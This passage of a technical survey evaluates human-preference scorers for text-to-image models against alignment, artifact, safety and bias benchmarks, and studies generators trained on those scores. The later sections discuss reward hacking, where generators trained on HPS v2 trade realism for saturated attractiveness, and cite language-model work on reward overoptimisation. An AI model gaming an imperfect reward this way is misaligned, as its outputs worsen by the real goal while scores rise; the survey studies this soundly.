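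The pattern extends to real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures from a photography dataset in which blur, grain or extreme exposure appeared to be deliberate. For each picture, a generator made a clean image of the same content, and HPSv3 scored both against a caption describing the content and the style. The clean images scored 5.9 points higher on average, although they lacked the style the caption asked for. HPSv3 scores mostly fall between 0 and 15. For pictures that imitated the flaws of old film, the gap was 13.2 points.

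## How the scores do on tests of prompt following

Compositional tests check whether generated images match prompts that combine objects, attributes, counts and relations. Researchers can use the same prompts and images to test scorers. They ask people to rate how well each image matches its prompt, regardless of how good it looks, and measure how closely the scores follow those ratings. Unlike preference labels, these ratings separate prompt alignment from artifacts and aesthetics.

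### How the tests check an image

The older tests use an object detector, a network that finds objects in an image, names them and draws a box around each. For "two grey cats on a red sofa", the detector would count the cats, a second network would classify the colours inside the boxes, and the box positions would show how the cats and the sofa are arranged. *GenEval* (2023) introduced a widely used test of this kind. Its results matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, which is CLIP's similarity between image and prompt, matched the annotators 80% of the time. The detector was 22 points better than CLIPScore on counting but slightly worse on single objects and colours.

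A detector that suited older images may not suit newer ones. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its images that GenEval's detector had marked as wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit left out images that the detector had passed, so it could only raise the score. But if five out of six rejections are mistakes, the test is not much help in judging which of two strong generators is better.

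Other tests use questions about the image. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, such as "Who is pointing at the child?" for the prompt "parent pointing at child". A visual question answering (VQA) model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) adds dependencies between questions, so a question about whether the sofa is red counts only if there is a sofa.

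The questions can omit part of the prompt. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, tried DSG on a prompt about someone who talks angrily on the phone while another person sits happily. DSG generated separate questions about whether "the someone" was talking angrily and whether "the someone" was talking on the phone, so an image with one person shouting and another on the phone could get a yes to both.

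Lin and colleagues' alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question:

VQAScore(image, prompt) = P("yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.7. The main version uses CLIP-FlanT5, a model that can process the image differently depending on the question. Its training data contained 665,000 question-answering examples and no preference labels, so its score has no built-in reward for beauty. The model miscounts large groups, misses small objects and misreads ambiguous phrases, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

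GenEval 2 replaces GenEval's detector with a VLM that answers a separate question about each requirement. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the results, and repeats the questions with a second VLM as a check. The choice of mean matters because an image that scores 0.99 on three requirements and 0.01 on a fourth has an arithmetic mean of 0.75 but a geometric mean of 0.31.

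### GenAI-Bench

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) provides the most cited comparison of preference scorers with VQAScore. Professional designers wrote its 1,600 prompts. About half need only basic skills, such as showing the right attributes, scenes and relations. The rest also require counting, comparing, telling similar objects apart, or handling negation or words like "every". Three annotators used a 1-to-5 scale to rate how well images from six generators matched their prompts. The best generator, DALL-E 3, averaged 4.3 on basic prompts and 3.4 on advanced ones. All six generators are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

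| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 49.6 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| CLIPScore | 50.8 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| DSG | 54.6 | 29.3 | 22.4 |
| ImageReward | 56.6 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| PickScore | 57.1 | 35.4 | 25.0 |
| VQAScore | 64.1 | 49.9 | 39.8 |

Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of image pairs on which the scorer and the human ratings agree about whether the first image is better than, worse than or tied with the second. For each scorer, the researchers choose how small a score difference counts as a tie. Because there are three possible answers, the chance level isn't 50%. The Pearson and Kendall columns are correlations multiplied by 100. Pearson measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Kendall compares the order of pairs and leaves out ties.

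On these figures, HPS v2 follows the alignment ratings less closely than CLIPScore does. But the pairs are drawn from the whole dataset, which has 1,600 prompts and six generators. Each image shares its prompt with only 5 of the other 9,599, so nearly every comparison is between images for different prompts. Preference training does not set a baseline for each prompt, as the added constant g(prompt) showed earlier. VQAScore is a probability that a statement is true, which makes it easier to compare across prompts. Part of its lead could therefore come from comparisons across prompts, which preference scorers are not trained to make.

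A second experiment in *GenAI-Bench* avoids this problem. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) each generated nine images per prompt for 800 prompts. Each scorer picked one image from every set of nine, and the table shows how much higher people rated its picks than random ones.

| Scorer | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | SDXL, basic | SDXL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
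| ImageReward | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| PickScore | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| HPS v2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VQAScore | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Image with the highest human rating | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

With the prompt held fixed, HPS v2 does about as well as PickScore and better than CLIPScore. Both HPS v2 and PickScore come fairly close to VQAScore on basic prompts. They fall well behind it on advanced prompts, especially with DALL-E 3, where VQAScore gains 0.28 points and HPS v2 gains almost nothing. All the scorers fall far short of the last row, but that row overstates what is possible, because choosing the highest-rated image also favors images whose ratings are too high by chance.

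Human-preference reward models are particularly weak on negation. On prompts such as "a bookshelf with no books", pairwise accuracy is 44.4% for HPS v2, 46.6% for ImageReward and 47.9% for PickScore, compared with 58.3% for VQAScore and 64.0% for a version of VQAScore that uses GPT-4o. A scorer that treats a prompt as a bag of words will tend to give a higher score to an image of a bookshelf with books on it.

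### Swapping the captions

Winoground is harder. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the scorer has to match them. With images i₁ and i₂ and their captions t₁ and t₂, an item counts towards the image score only if the scorer picks the right image for both captions:

s(i₁, t₁) > s(i₂, t₁) and s(i₂, t₂) > s(i₁, t₂)

The text score requires the right caption for both images, and the group score requires all four comparisons to be right. Lin and colleagues report these percentages:

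| Scorer | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| HPS v2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| CLIPScore | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 15.3 | 12.8 |
| VQAScore | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

A trained scorer can do worse than chance if it responds too strongly to the image alone. A scorer that responded only to the image would prefer the same image under both captions, so it would get one of them wrong every time and have an image score of zero. An image score below 25%, the chance level, is therefore a sign that differences between the images affect the scores more than their match with the captions does. Similarly, a scorer whose baseline depends heavily on the prompt would choose the same caption for both images and get a text score near zero. This second fault doesn't matter when people compare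 images for one prompt, so HPS v2's text score is a poor guide to how well it works in ordinary use.

The image score does matter, and HPS v2 has the lowest. But CLIPScore's is also very low, so preference training can't be the main cause of low scores. The comparison isn't exact, because PickScore and HPS v2 started from a larger version of CLIP than the one in the table. Winoground's pictures are also hand-picked rather than generated, and the preference scorers were trained on few pictures of that kind. On EqBen, another matching test, the image scores were 26.4% for HPS v2, 36.4% for ImageReward, 39.3% for PickScore and 63.6% for VQAScore.

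ImageReward does better on sets of generated images that people have rated for alignment with the prompt. On one such set, TIFA160, its pairwise accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 71.2% for VQAScore, 59.4% for PickScore and 55.2% for HPS v2. The cross-attention in ImageReward's BLIP backbone may explain some of its lead over PickScore and HPS v2.

Lin and colleagues also ran the scorers on 100 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, after removing pairs with noisy labels or sexual content by hand. CLIPScore was right on 76% and PickScore on 70%, although PickScore had led a version of CLIP by almost ten points on the original test set. Sampling error is four or five points for each figure, so the difference could be due to chance. The filtering could also have lowered PickScore's result if the team treated a label as noisy when the user had chosen the less faithful image, because PickScore was trained to predict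 such choices.

### Separate results for alignment, errors, safety and bias

In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested scorers on separate sets of image pairs, each with a verifiable reason for preferring one image. Two images tie if their scores differ by less than a threshold. In the table, ties count as errors in the first number and are left out of the second.

| Scorer | Alignment | Artifacts | Safety |
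|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.1 / 59.5 | 34.4 / 68.4 | 12.7 / 33.3 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 32.4 / 52.7 | 69.6 / 92.5 | 27.0 / 53.6 |
| ImageReward | 50.9 / 64.7 | 63.5 / 81.8 | 24.9 / 38.7 |
| PickScore | 58.8 / 64.6 | 83.8 / 89.6 | 37.2 / 42.2 |
| HPS v2.1 | 47.3 / 70.1 | 67.3 / 93.5 | 18.8 / 41.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | 97.6 / 98.7 | 35.3 / 100.0 |

The ranking of PickScore and HPS v2.1 on alignment depends on how ties are counted. PickScore leads by 11.5 points if ties are errors and trails by 5.5 if they are left out. Dividing a scorer's accuracy with ties as errors by its accuracy without them gives the rough share of comparisons that weren't ties, which was 91% for PickScore and 67% for HPS v2.1. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that HPS v2.1 is noisier. The difference in ties could also come from the scorers' different scales. HPS v2.1 gives typical images about 0.28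 and PickScore gives them about 22, so a tie threshold suited to one scale would produce far too many or too few ties on the other.

PickScore's correlation with the earlier plausibility ratings was practically zero, but in the artifact test it picks the undamaged image in about 90% of the pairs it decides. Chen and colleagues made the rejected images by regenerating part of a person in distorted form or by adding blur, so the two images in a pair have the same subject and prompt. PickScore evidently does respond to some visible errors when the images differ little in other ways. But blur and crude distortion are easier to detect than a sixth finger, and the aesthetic predictor detects them even more often than PickScore does.

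In the safety pairs, the preference scorers give the higher score to the harmful image more often than to the safe one. To make some of these pairs, Chen and colleagues took a harmful prompt, removed its one or two most toxic words and generated an image from each version. If the scorers were given the original prompt, the harmful image would match it better, which could explain the result. The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, scores the safe image higher in about 50% of pairs, which fits this explanation. ImageReward's annotators were told to put harmlessness above alignment, but it scores the safe image higher in only 38.7% of pairs, excluding ties. Few of its training images carried any safety mark, which may help explain this.

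To test for bias, the benchmark varies the age, race, gender and other traits of a person shown in an occupation, and counts how often two versions get nearly the same score. The rates were 31.0% for PickScore, 40.9% for ImageReward, 55.0% for HPS v2.1 and 65.8% for GPT-4o. These rates also depend on the threshold for counting two scores as the same. PickScore's widely spaced scores help it when ties count as errors, but make it look more biased here.

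### Which scorer suits which prompt

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scorers with human ratings on 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that groups prompts by type of difficulty. The table gives rank correlations for six of the scorers. "HPS" here means HPS v1.

| Prompt category | CLIP | PickScore | HPS v1 | ImageReward | VQAScore | LAION predictor |
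|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Position in the picture | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Position in depth | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Actions and other relations | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Counts | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
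| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

ImageReward performs much closer to VQAScore here than on Winoground, and does better than it in five of the eight categories. The aesthetic predictor's correlations are all 0.20 or less, so general attractiveness can't account for ImageReward's results. This is some of the best evidence that a preference scorer can measure prompt alignment to a useful degree, at least for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and other methods of that period.

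PickScore, the best preference scorer on GenAI-Bench, does worse than plain CLIP in seven of the eight categories. HPS v1 does well, but HPS v2 comes last on GenAI-Bench. This may be because HPS v1 learned from unguided choices among images from one generator, while HPS v2 learned from rankings made under a rule that put aesthetics first. But the prompts and generators also differ, and neither study tested both versions.

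Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) used these correlations in *CARINOX* to choose scorers for improving images. They picked the four that most often ranked in the top three (HPS, ImageReward, VQAScore and DA Score, which is based on questions about each object's attributes) and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise all four scores at once. DA Score worked well by itself for colour and shape, while HPS was particularly effective for counts and positions in the picture. VQAScore alone improved the average less than the other three did, despite its high correlations, so a scorer that judges finished images well isn't necessarily the best one to optimise.

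In the same study, people rated the results for alignment on 200 prompts. The fast generator SD-Turbo averaged 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 without adjustment and 0.75 with the full method. An older method, ReNO, which uses CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 but no question-answering model, raised the average to 0.62. Similarity and preference scores, used together, can therefore help a weak generator follow prompts.

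Such comparisons are less reliable for actions and other relations between objects when researchers use T2I-CompBench++'s automatic scores instead of human ratings. The benchmark measures these relations by CLIP similarity, which hardly varies between generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets 0.308 and the much stronger DALL-E 3 gets 0.300. Kasaei and colleagues found that many VQA-based scores cluster near the maximum of 1, so they can't separate good images from better ones.

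### Longer prompts and newer judges

By 2026, strong generators were scoring near the maximum on the older question-based tests. Ban and colleagues ran 11 commercial systems on DSG and on DPG-Bench, a similar test with longer prompts. Scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 on DSG and from 0.89 to 0.97 on DPG-Bench. The same systems scored between 0.52 and 0.86 on the group's own test, Arena-T2I Hard, whose long user prompts contain about 30 requirements each.

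The questions form a graph in which some depend on others. If an image has no sphere, the question "Is the sphere blue?" automatically counts as failed, so the image can't score points for the colour of some other object. One person checked 1,810 answers, and the most accurate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with that person on 93.0% of them. At that rate the judge gets about two answers wrong per prompt, though random errors largely average out over 310 prompts. When a different language model wrote the questions, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09 but no system moved more than one place in the ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

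Ban and colleagues also compared this ranking with a public leaderboard on which users vote for the image they prefer. Recraft V4 was 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 systems at following prompts, while HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th on the leaderboard but tenth at following prompts. They call the leaderboard a weak proxy for faithfulness. But their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.65 across all 11 systems, so general preference predicts prompt following fairly well, with some large exceptions.

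There is less evidence on how well the newer preference scorers judge alignment. HPSv3's result on the MMRB2 pairs described earlier is for overall preference. Its developers trained UnifiedReward, a VLM, on several visual tasks together to give one score for both aesthetics and prompt following. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) uses UnifiedReward to evaluate trained generators, and Ban and colleagues use it as a training reward, but neither reports how often it picks the better-aligned image. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, the model's HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but the share of requirements it met fell by about 14%.

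Newer tests address some of the older ones' faults. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps generating new prompts so that developers can't tune a generator to a fixed list, but its results still depend on the model that judges the images. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of wrong scores from GenEval, TIFA, DPG-Bench and EvalMuse. EvalMuse has difficulty with negation and counting, even though its developers trained it on 40,000 human ratings.

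### A red cube on a blue sphere

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on a blue sphere" and there are four images. Two are correct, one attractive and one plain. The other two, also one attractive and one plain, wrongly show a blue cube on a red sphere. An alignment test uses the four pairs that contain one correct and one wrong image. The table shows how a scorer would do if it followed HPD v2's aesthetics-first rule perfectly, and how one would do if it responded only to looks.

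| Correct image | Wrong image | Scorer that follows the rule | Scorer that uses only looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Attractive | Right | Guesses |
| Plain | Plain | Right | Guesses |
| Attractive | Plain | Right | Right |
| Plain | Attractive | Wrong | Wrong |

The first scorer gets 75% and the second averages 50%. In the last row, the attractive image must win under the rule, but the correct image must win to pass the alignment test. A scorer that follows the rule must therefore fail the test in that row, even if it can tell the two arrangements apart perfectly.

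Only the first two rows, where the images are equally attractive, show whether a scorer can detect the difference in composition. In the last two rows, both scorers get the same one right and the same one wrong. The overall percentage doesn't show whether a scorer can detect composition unless the reader knows the mix of pairs. If 40% of a test's pairs are conflicts and the rest are matched for looks, the rule-following scorer gets 60%. A scorer that uses only looks also gets 60% on a test where 40% of the pairs are matched, 40% have a prettier correct image, and 20% are conflicts.

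MJ-Bench's alignment pairs are closer to a fair test than most. The aesthetic predictor is right on only 52.7% of the pairs it decides, so looks, as it measures them, are little help in picking the right image. HPS v2.1's score of 70.1% therefore probably reflects some use of the prompt. But the predictor would also score near 50% if looks favoured the right image in some pairs and the wrong image in about as many others. In that case, HPS v2.1 could be losing many points by following its annotators' rule.

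Researchers could settle this without collecting new labels, because the dataset behind the Multi-dimensional Preference Score has separate ratings for aesthetics, detail and alignment. They could select pairs of images with equal aesthetics and detail ratings but different alignment ratings, ideally from the same generator, and run every scorer on them. A second group of pairs, in which the better-aligned image has the lower aesthetics rating, would show how heavily each scorer weights aesthetics relative to alignment.

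### Dismiss the scores or test them?

The scores contain some information about prompt following. ImageReward's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings on texture prompts, and picking from nine SDXL images with PickScore or HPS v2 improved alignment on both basic and advanced prompts. But a high score doesn't prove that an image follows its prompt. The labels blend alignment with looks and errors, so an image that doesn't match its prompt can still score high, whatever the model's accuracy.

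A preference scorer can still be useful alongside a separate measure of alignment, because it helps judge appeal, which alignment tests don't measure. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and their checklist together, its checklist score rose by 10.5% and its PickScore by 3.5%. In a similar experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they replaced PickScore with a list of yes-or-no questions about aesthetics, got slightly worse results and used about ten times as much computation.

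Preference scores need to be tested on prompt following because some papers describe them as measuring it. *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) describes HPS v2 as enabling "robust evaluation of prompt-aligned generation quality", and *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* describes one preference score as predicting preferences by evaluating how well an image aligns with its prompt. Other papers are more careful. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, describes ImageReward as taking account of both alignment and perceptual quality. Readers of the stronger descriptions need to know how far the scores depart from human judgements of alignment, and they can't work that out just from knowing that the labels are blended.

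The size of the gap depends on how the scorers are compared. HPS v2 trails PickScore by 7.5 points on GenAI-Bench but nearly equals it when both choose among images for one prompt. On MJ-Bench, leaving out ties moves HPS v2.1 from behind PickScore to ahead of it. Reporting one number per scorer would add to the confusion. It would be more useful to compare only images for the same prompt and to report results by skill, with matched pairs separate from conflicts. The present results still show fairly firmly that preference scores are poor evidence about negation and other advanced skills.

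Another objection is that alignment tests are unfair to HPS v2, because Wu and colleagues told its annotators to put the better-looking image first. This is a good defence on conflict pairs, where a low score isn't evidence of bad training. But if anything it weakens the case for citing HPS v2 as evidence of prompt following, because it means the scorer was trained to rank attractive images first even when they match the prompt less well.

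The defence doesn't apply to PickScore, whose users had no rule, and it only partly covers HPS v2, because HPD v2's guideline had annotators choose by alignment when two images were about equally appealing. If two pictures are equally attractive and HPS v2 can't distinguish a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere, it has failed by its own annotators' standard.

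## What happens to artifacts when image generators are trained on these scores

Preference accuracy and alignment tests both use existing images. Training a generator on a score is a different kind of test, because the generator changes in whatever way raises the score. If vivid colours raise the score and a fifth leg on a cat doesn't lower it, training will make the generator's pictures more vivid but won't discourage the extra leg.

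Training on a score that doesn't measure artifacts makes them more common only if they tend to accompany something the score rewards. Suppose a score rewards only vividness, and half of a generator's images are vivid. If 40% of the vivid images and 20% of the muted ones contain an artifact, the overall rate is 30%. Once the generator learns to make only vivid images, the rate rises to 40%. If the two rates were equal, training would leave the overall rate unchanged.

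*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal in a way that makes the result worse by the goal itself. Under this definition, a generator that makes as many artifacts after training as before has only failed to improve on something the reward didn't cover, which doesn't count as reward hacking.

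Reward hacking is well known in language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better one. This happened both when they trained on the reward and when they only picked the highest-scoring of many outputs. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, notes that a scorer's accuracy on fixed pairs is an imperfect guide to the effects of optimising against it.

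### How a score changes a generator

A diffusion generator starts from noise and removes it in steps. Xu and colleagues found that in a 40-step run, ImageReward could generally tell good results from bad ones after about 30 steps. Their training method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), runs the generator to a random late step, predicts the finished image from there and scores the prediction. Because ImageReward is a neural network, the method can calculate what small change to each pixel would raise the score, and it uses this information to adjust the generator's weights. A second loss, on ordinary captioned images, limits overfitting.

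Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs only the scores. The generator makes several images for one prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The strength of the push on image i is its advantage:

advantage_i = (r_i − average score in the group) / spread of the scores

Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels here, as it does in a preference pair. If all the images tie, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. Because the advantages are divided by the spread, a gap of 0.01 between two HPS v2 scores can affect training as much as a gap of 1 between two ImageReward scores, so a small quirk in a scorer can have a large effect.

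ReFL may make reward hacking easier because it gives the generator more precise information about how to raise the score. Shen and colleagues, who trained FLUX.1-dev on the difference between two scores, argue that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking when they adjust only a few denoising steps.

### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. They compared four rewards:

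- HPS v2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, used to check for the requested objects and their arrangement
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS v2 and the detector together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers tracked eight existing scores. Training on HPS v2 raised the HPS v2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM had the opposite effect. Combining HPS v2 with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains.

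PickScore did not rise consistently in any of the runs, even though, like HPS v2, it was trained on human preferences. The gain in HPS v2 therefore seems to reflect something specific to that scorer. But when Yue and colleagues trained Flux.1-dev on PickScore, HPS v2.1 and ImageReward rose with it, so agreement between preference scores depends on the generator and the training. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS v2 run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

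The images changed in line with the scores. HPS v2 led to saturated colours and striking backgrounds, and the detector and ORM led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Deformed objects appeared under all four rewards, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues conclude that these rewards all miss errors in the structure of objects. The images suggest this, but the researchers don't count the deformities or show the untrained Janus-Pro's images for the same prompts. A weak generator may have drawn bad tennis rackets even before training. The researchers' own measure of artifacts didn't improve meaningfully during training with any of the rewards. This is good evidence that training didn't fix the artifacts, but weaker evidence that it caused them.

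A flaw that appears under every reward could also come from the training method. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) traces reward hacking to a generator's drift during optimisation. In its experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, all the training methods used the same preference pairs, but some visibly degraded the images while others kept them closer to their original quality.

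### Clean images against flawed ones

Hong and colleagues also tested the scorers without training an image generator on them. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people judged clean and one that people judged to contain artifacts. A scorer gets 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring it lower. In the table, DeQA and MANIQA are general measures of image quality, and ArtifactReward is the researchers' own scorer.

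| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
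| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

A scorer that guessed on every pair would average 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.25/202), or about 0.035. HPS v2 is only one standard error above 0.5, so its result is indistinguishable from guessing. ImageReward is five standard errors above 0.5. Its annotators judged fidelity by a criterion that covered errors as well as beauty, which may explain some of its lead. The aesthetic predictor is 2.4 standard errors below 0.5, so it probably favours the flawed images in this set.

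Grounding DINO gives both images the same score in 143 pairs because it checks which objects are present and where they are, not how well the generator drew them. In one published pair, a clean and a flawed picture of a handbag to the left of a toaster both score 0.9. In the 59 pairs where the scores differ, the clean image scores higher in 46, possibly because the detector fails to recognise badly deformed objects.

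The detector's 0.58 and HPS v2's 0.53 therefore come from very different behaviour. Ties also reduce random variation, so the detector's standard error under guessing is only about 0.019, and 0.58 is clearly better than chance. In a method like GRPO, a tie between a clean and a flawed image doesn't push the generator towards either one. HPS v2 always pushes it towards one of them, but on these pairs it favours the flawed image almost as often as the clean one.

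HPS v2.1 and the aesthetic predictor did far better on MJ-Bench's artifact pairs, where the images differed in little except the artifacts. The images in Hong and colleagues' pairs may also differ in colour and composition. If a score responds strongly to those differences, they can outweigh an artifact such as a bent racket.

Hong and colleagues don't say which generator made the image pairs or who labelled them. If the flawed images came from generators already trained on HPS v2, it would score them unusually high for their quality and so be less accurate on these pairs. The pairs would still be a relevant test of HPS v2 as a training reward, but they would understate how well it detects artifacts in images from generators not trained on it.

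### A separate reward for clean images

ArtifactReward uses an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and doesn't change its weights. It asks the VLM whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and converts the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

Only the wording of the question is fitted to data. Hong and colleagues started with a one-line question and about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model takes examples the VLM got wrong, generates possible reasons for the errors and rewrites the question. The procedure keeps the versions that best predict the labels. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. But the VLM doesn't get the original prompt, so it can't reliably distinguish a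 deliberate five-legged cat from an error.

Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs are separate from the images they used to refine the question. If the two sets overlap, ArtifactReward's 0.80 overstates its accuracy on new images. *ArtifactLens* (2026) independently supports the general approach, since it also finds that a VLM can detect artifacts with a few hundred labels. It divides the task among specialized detectors, such as one for deformed hands and another for missing legs, and shows the VLM similar images in pairs that differ in the relevant defect.

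Artifact scorers can learn shortcuts of their own. In *MagicMirror* (2025), a dataset of labelled artifacts, abnormal human anatomy is the most common kind. Generators draw so few correct hands that a scorer trained on such data could learn to treat every image with hands as flawed. A generator trained on that scorer's output could then earn a high reward by hiding people's hands.

### What benchmark averages show

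Hong and colleagues tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark by Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025). Its 1,000 prompts require some general knowledge, such as what Einstein's favourite musical instrument was. GPT-4o rates each image from 0 to 2 on three criteria. Consistency is how fully the image reflects the prompt. Realism covers physical laws, materials, spatial relationships and resemblance to a photograph. Aesthetic quality covers composition, colour and style. The table shows average ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

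| Training reward | 1B consistency | 1B realism | 1B aesthetics | 7B consistency | 7B realism | 7B aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS v2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS v2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
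| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS v2 + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS v2 + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

On the smaller model, training on HPS v2 raised all three averages, including realism, with no visible harm. On the larger model, realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and aesthetics rose by 0.100, as expected if the generator trades plausibility for attractiveness. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of a difference between two averages, each over 1,000 separate images, is at most about 0.022. The fall in realism is more than three times that, while the fall in consistency, from 0.434 to 0.416, could be due to chance. This calculation accounts for the choice of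 prompts but not for variation between training runs.

The smaller model may have had more room to improve, since almost any sensible reward can improve a poor generator. Both models are weak by current standards. The overall WISE score, which gives consistency a weight of 0.7, is 0.28 for the untrained 1B model and 0.47 for the 7B model. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports 0.80 for GPT-Image-1 under the same protocol and 0.89 for its own best system.

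Other benchmarks in the same study gave similar results. On a benchmark judged by two fine-tuned models, HPS v2 training lowered the 7B model's scores for visual quality and match to the prompt, but neither score fell for the 1B model. On EvalAlign, which measures how plausible an image's content is, HPS v2 training lowered the score slightly for both sizes, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854. An average can also hide a problem that affects a minority of images. *CriticHack* describes robots whose overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common.

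These averages suggest that not every reward makes artifacts worse. The 7B model's realism fell when it was trained with HPS v2 or the detector alone, but rose with ORM and with HPS v2 and the detector combined. The 1B model's realism rose with all four. However, realism is only a rough guide to artifacts, because GPT-4o may rate a well-drawn cartoon lower than a photorealistic image with a small defect.

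Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all eight comparisons. With HPS v2 on the 1B model, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while aesthetics fell from 0.612 to 0.547. That was still well above the untrained model's 0.379. Consistency rose slightly, so the generator doesn't seem to have avoided artifacts by leaving out requested objects. The fall in aesthetics is evidence that some of what HPS v2 encouraged, such as saturated colours, also raised GPT-4o's aesthetics scores.

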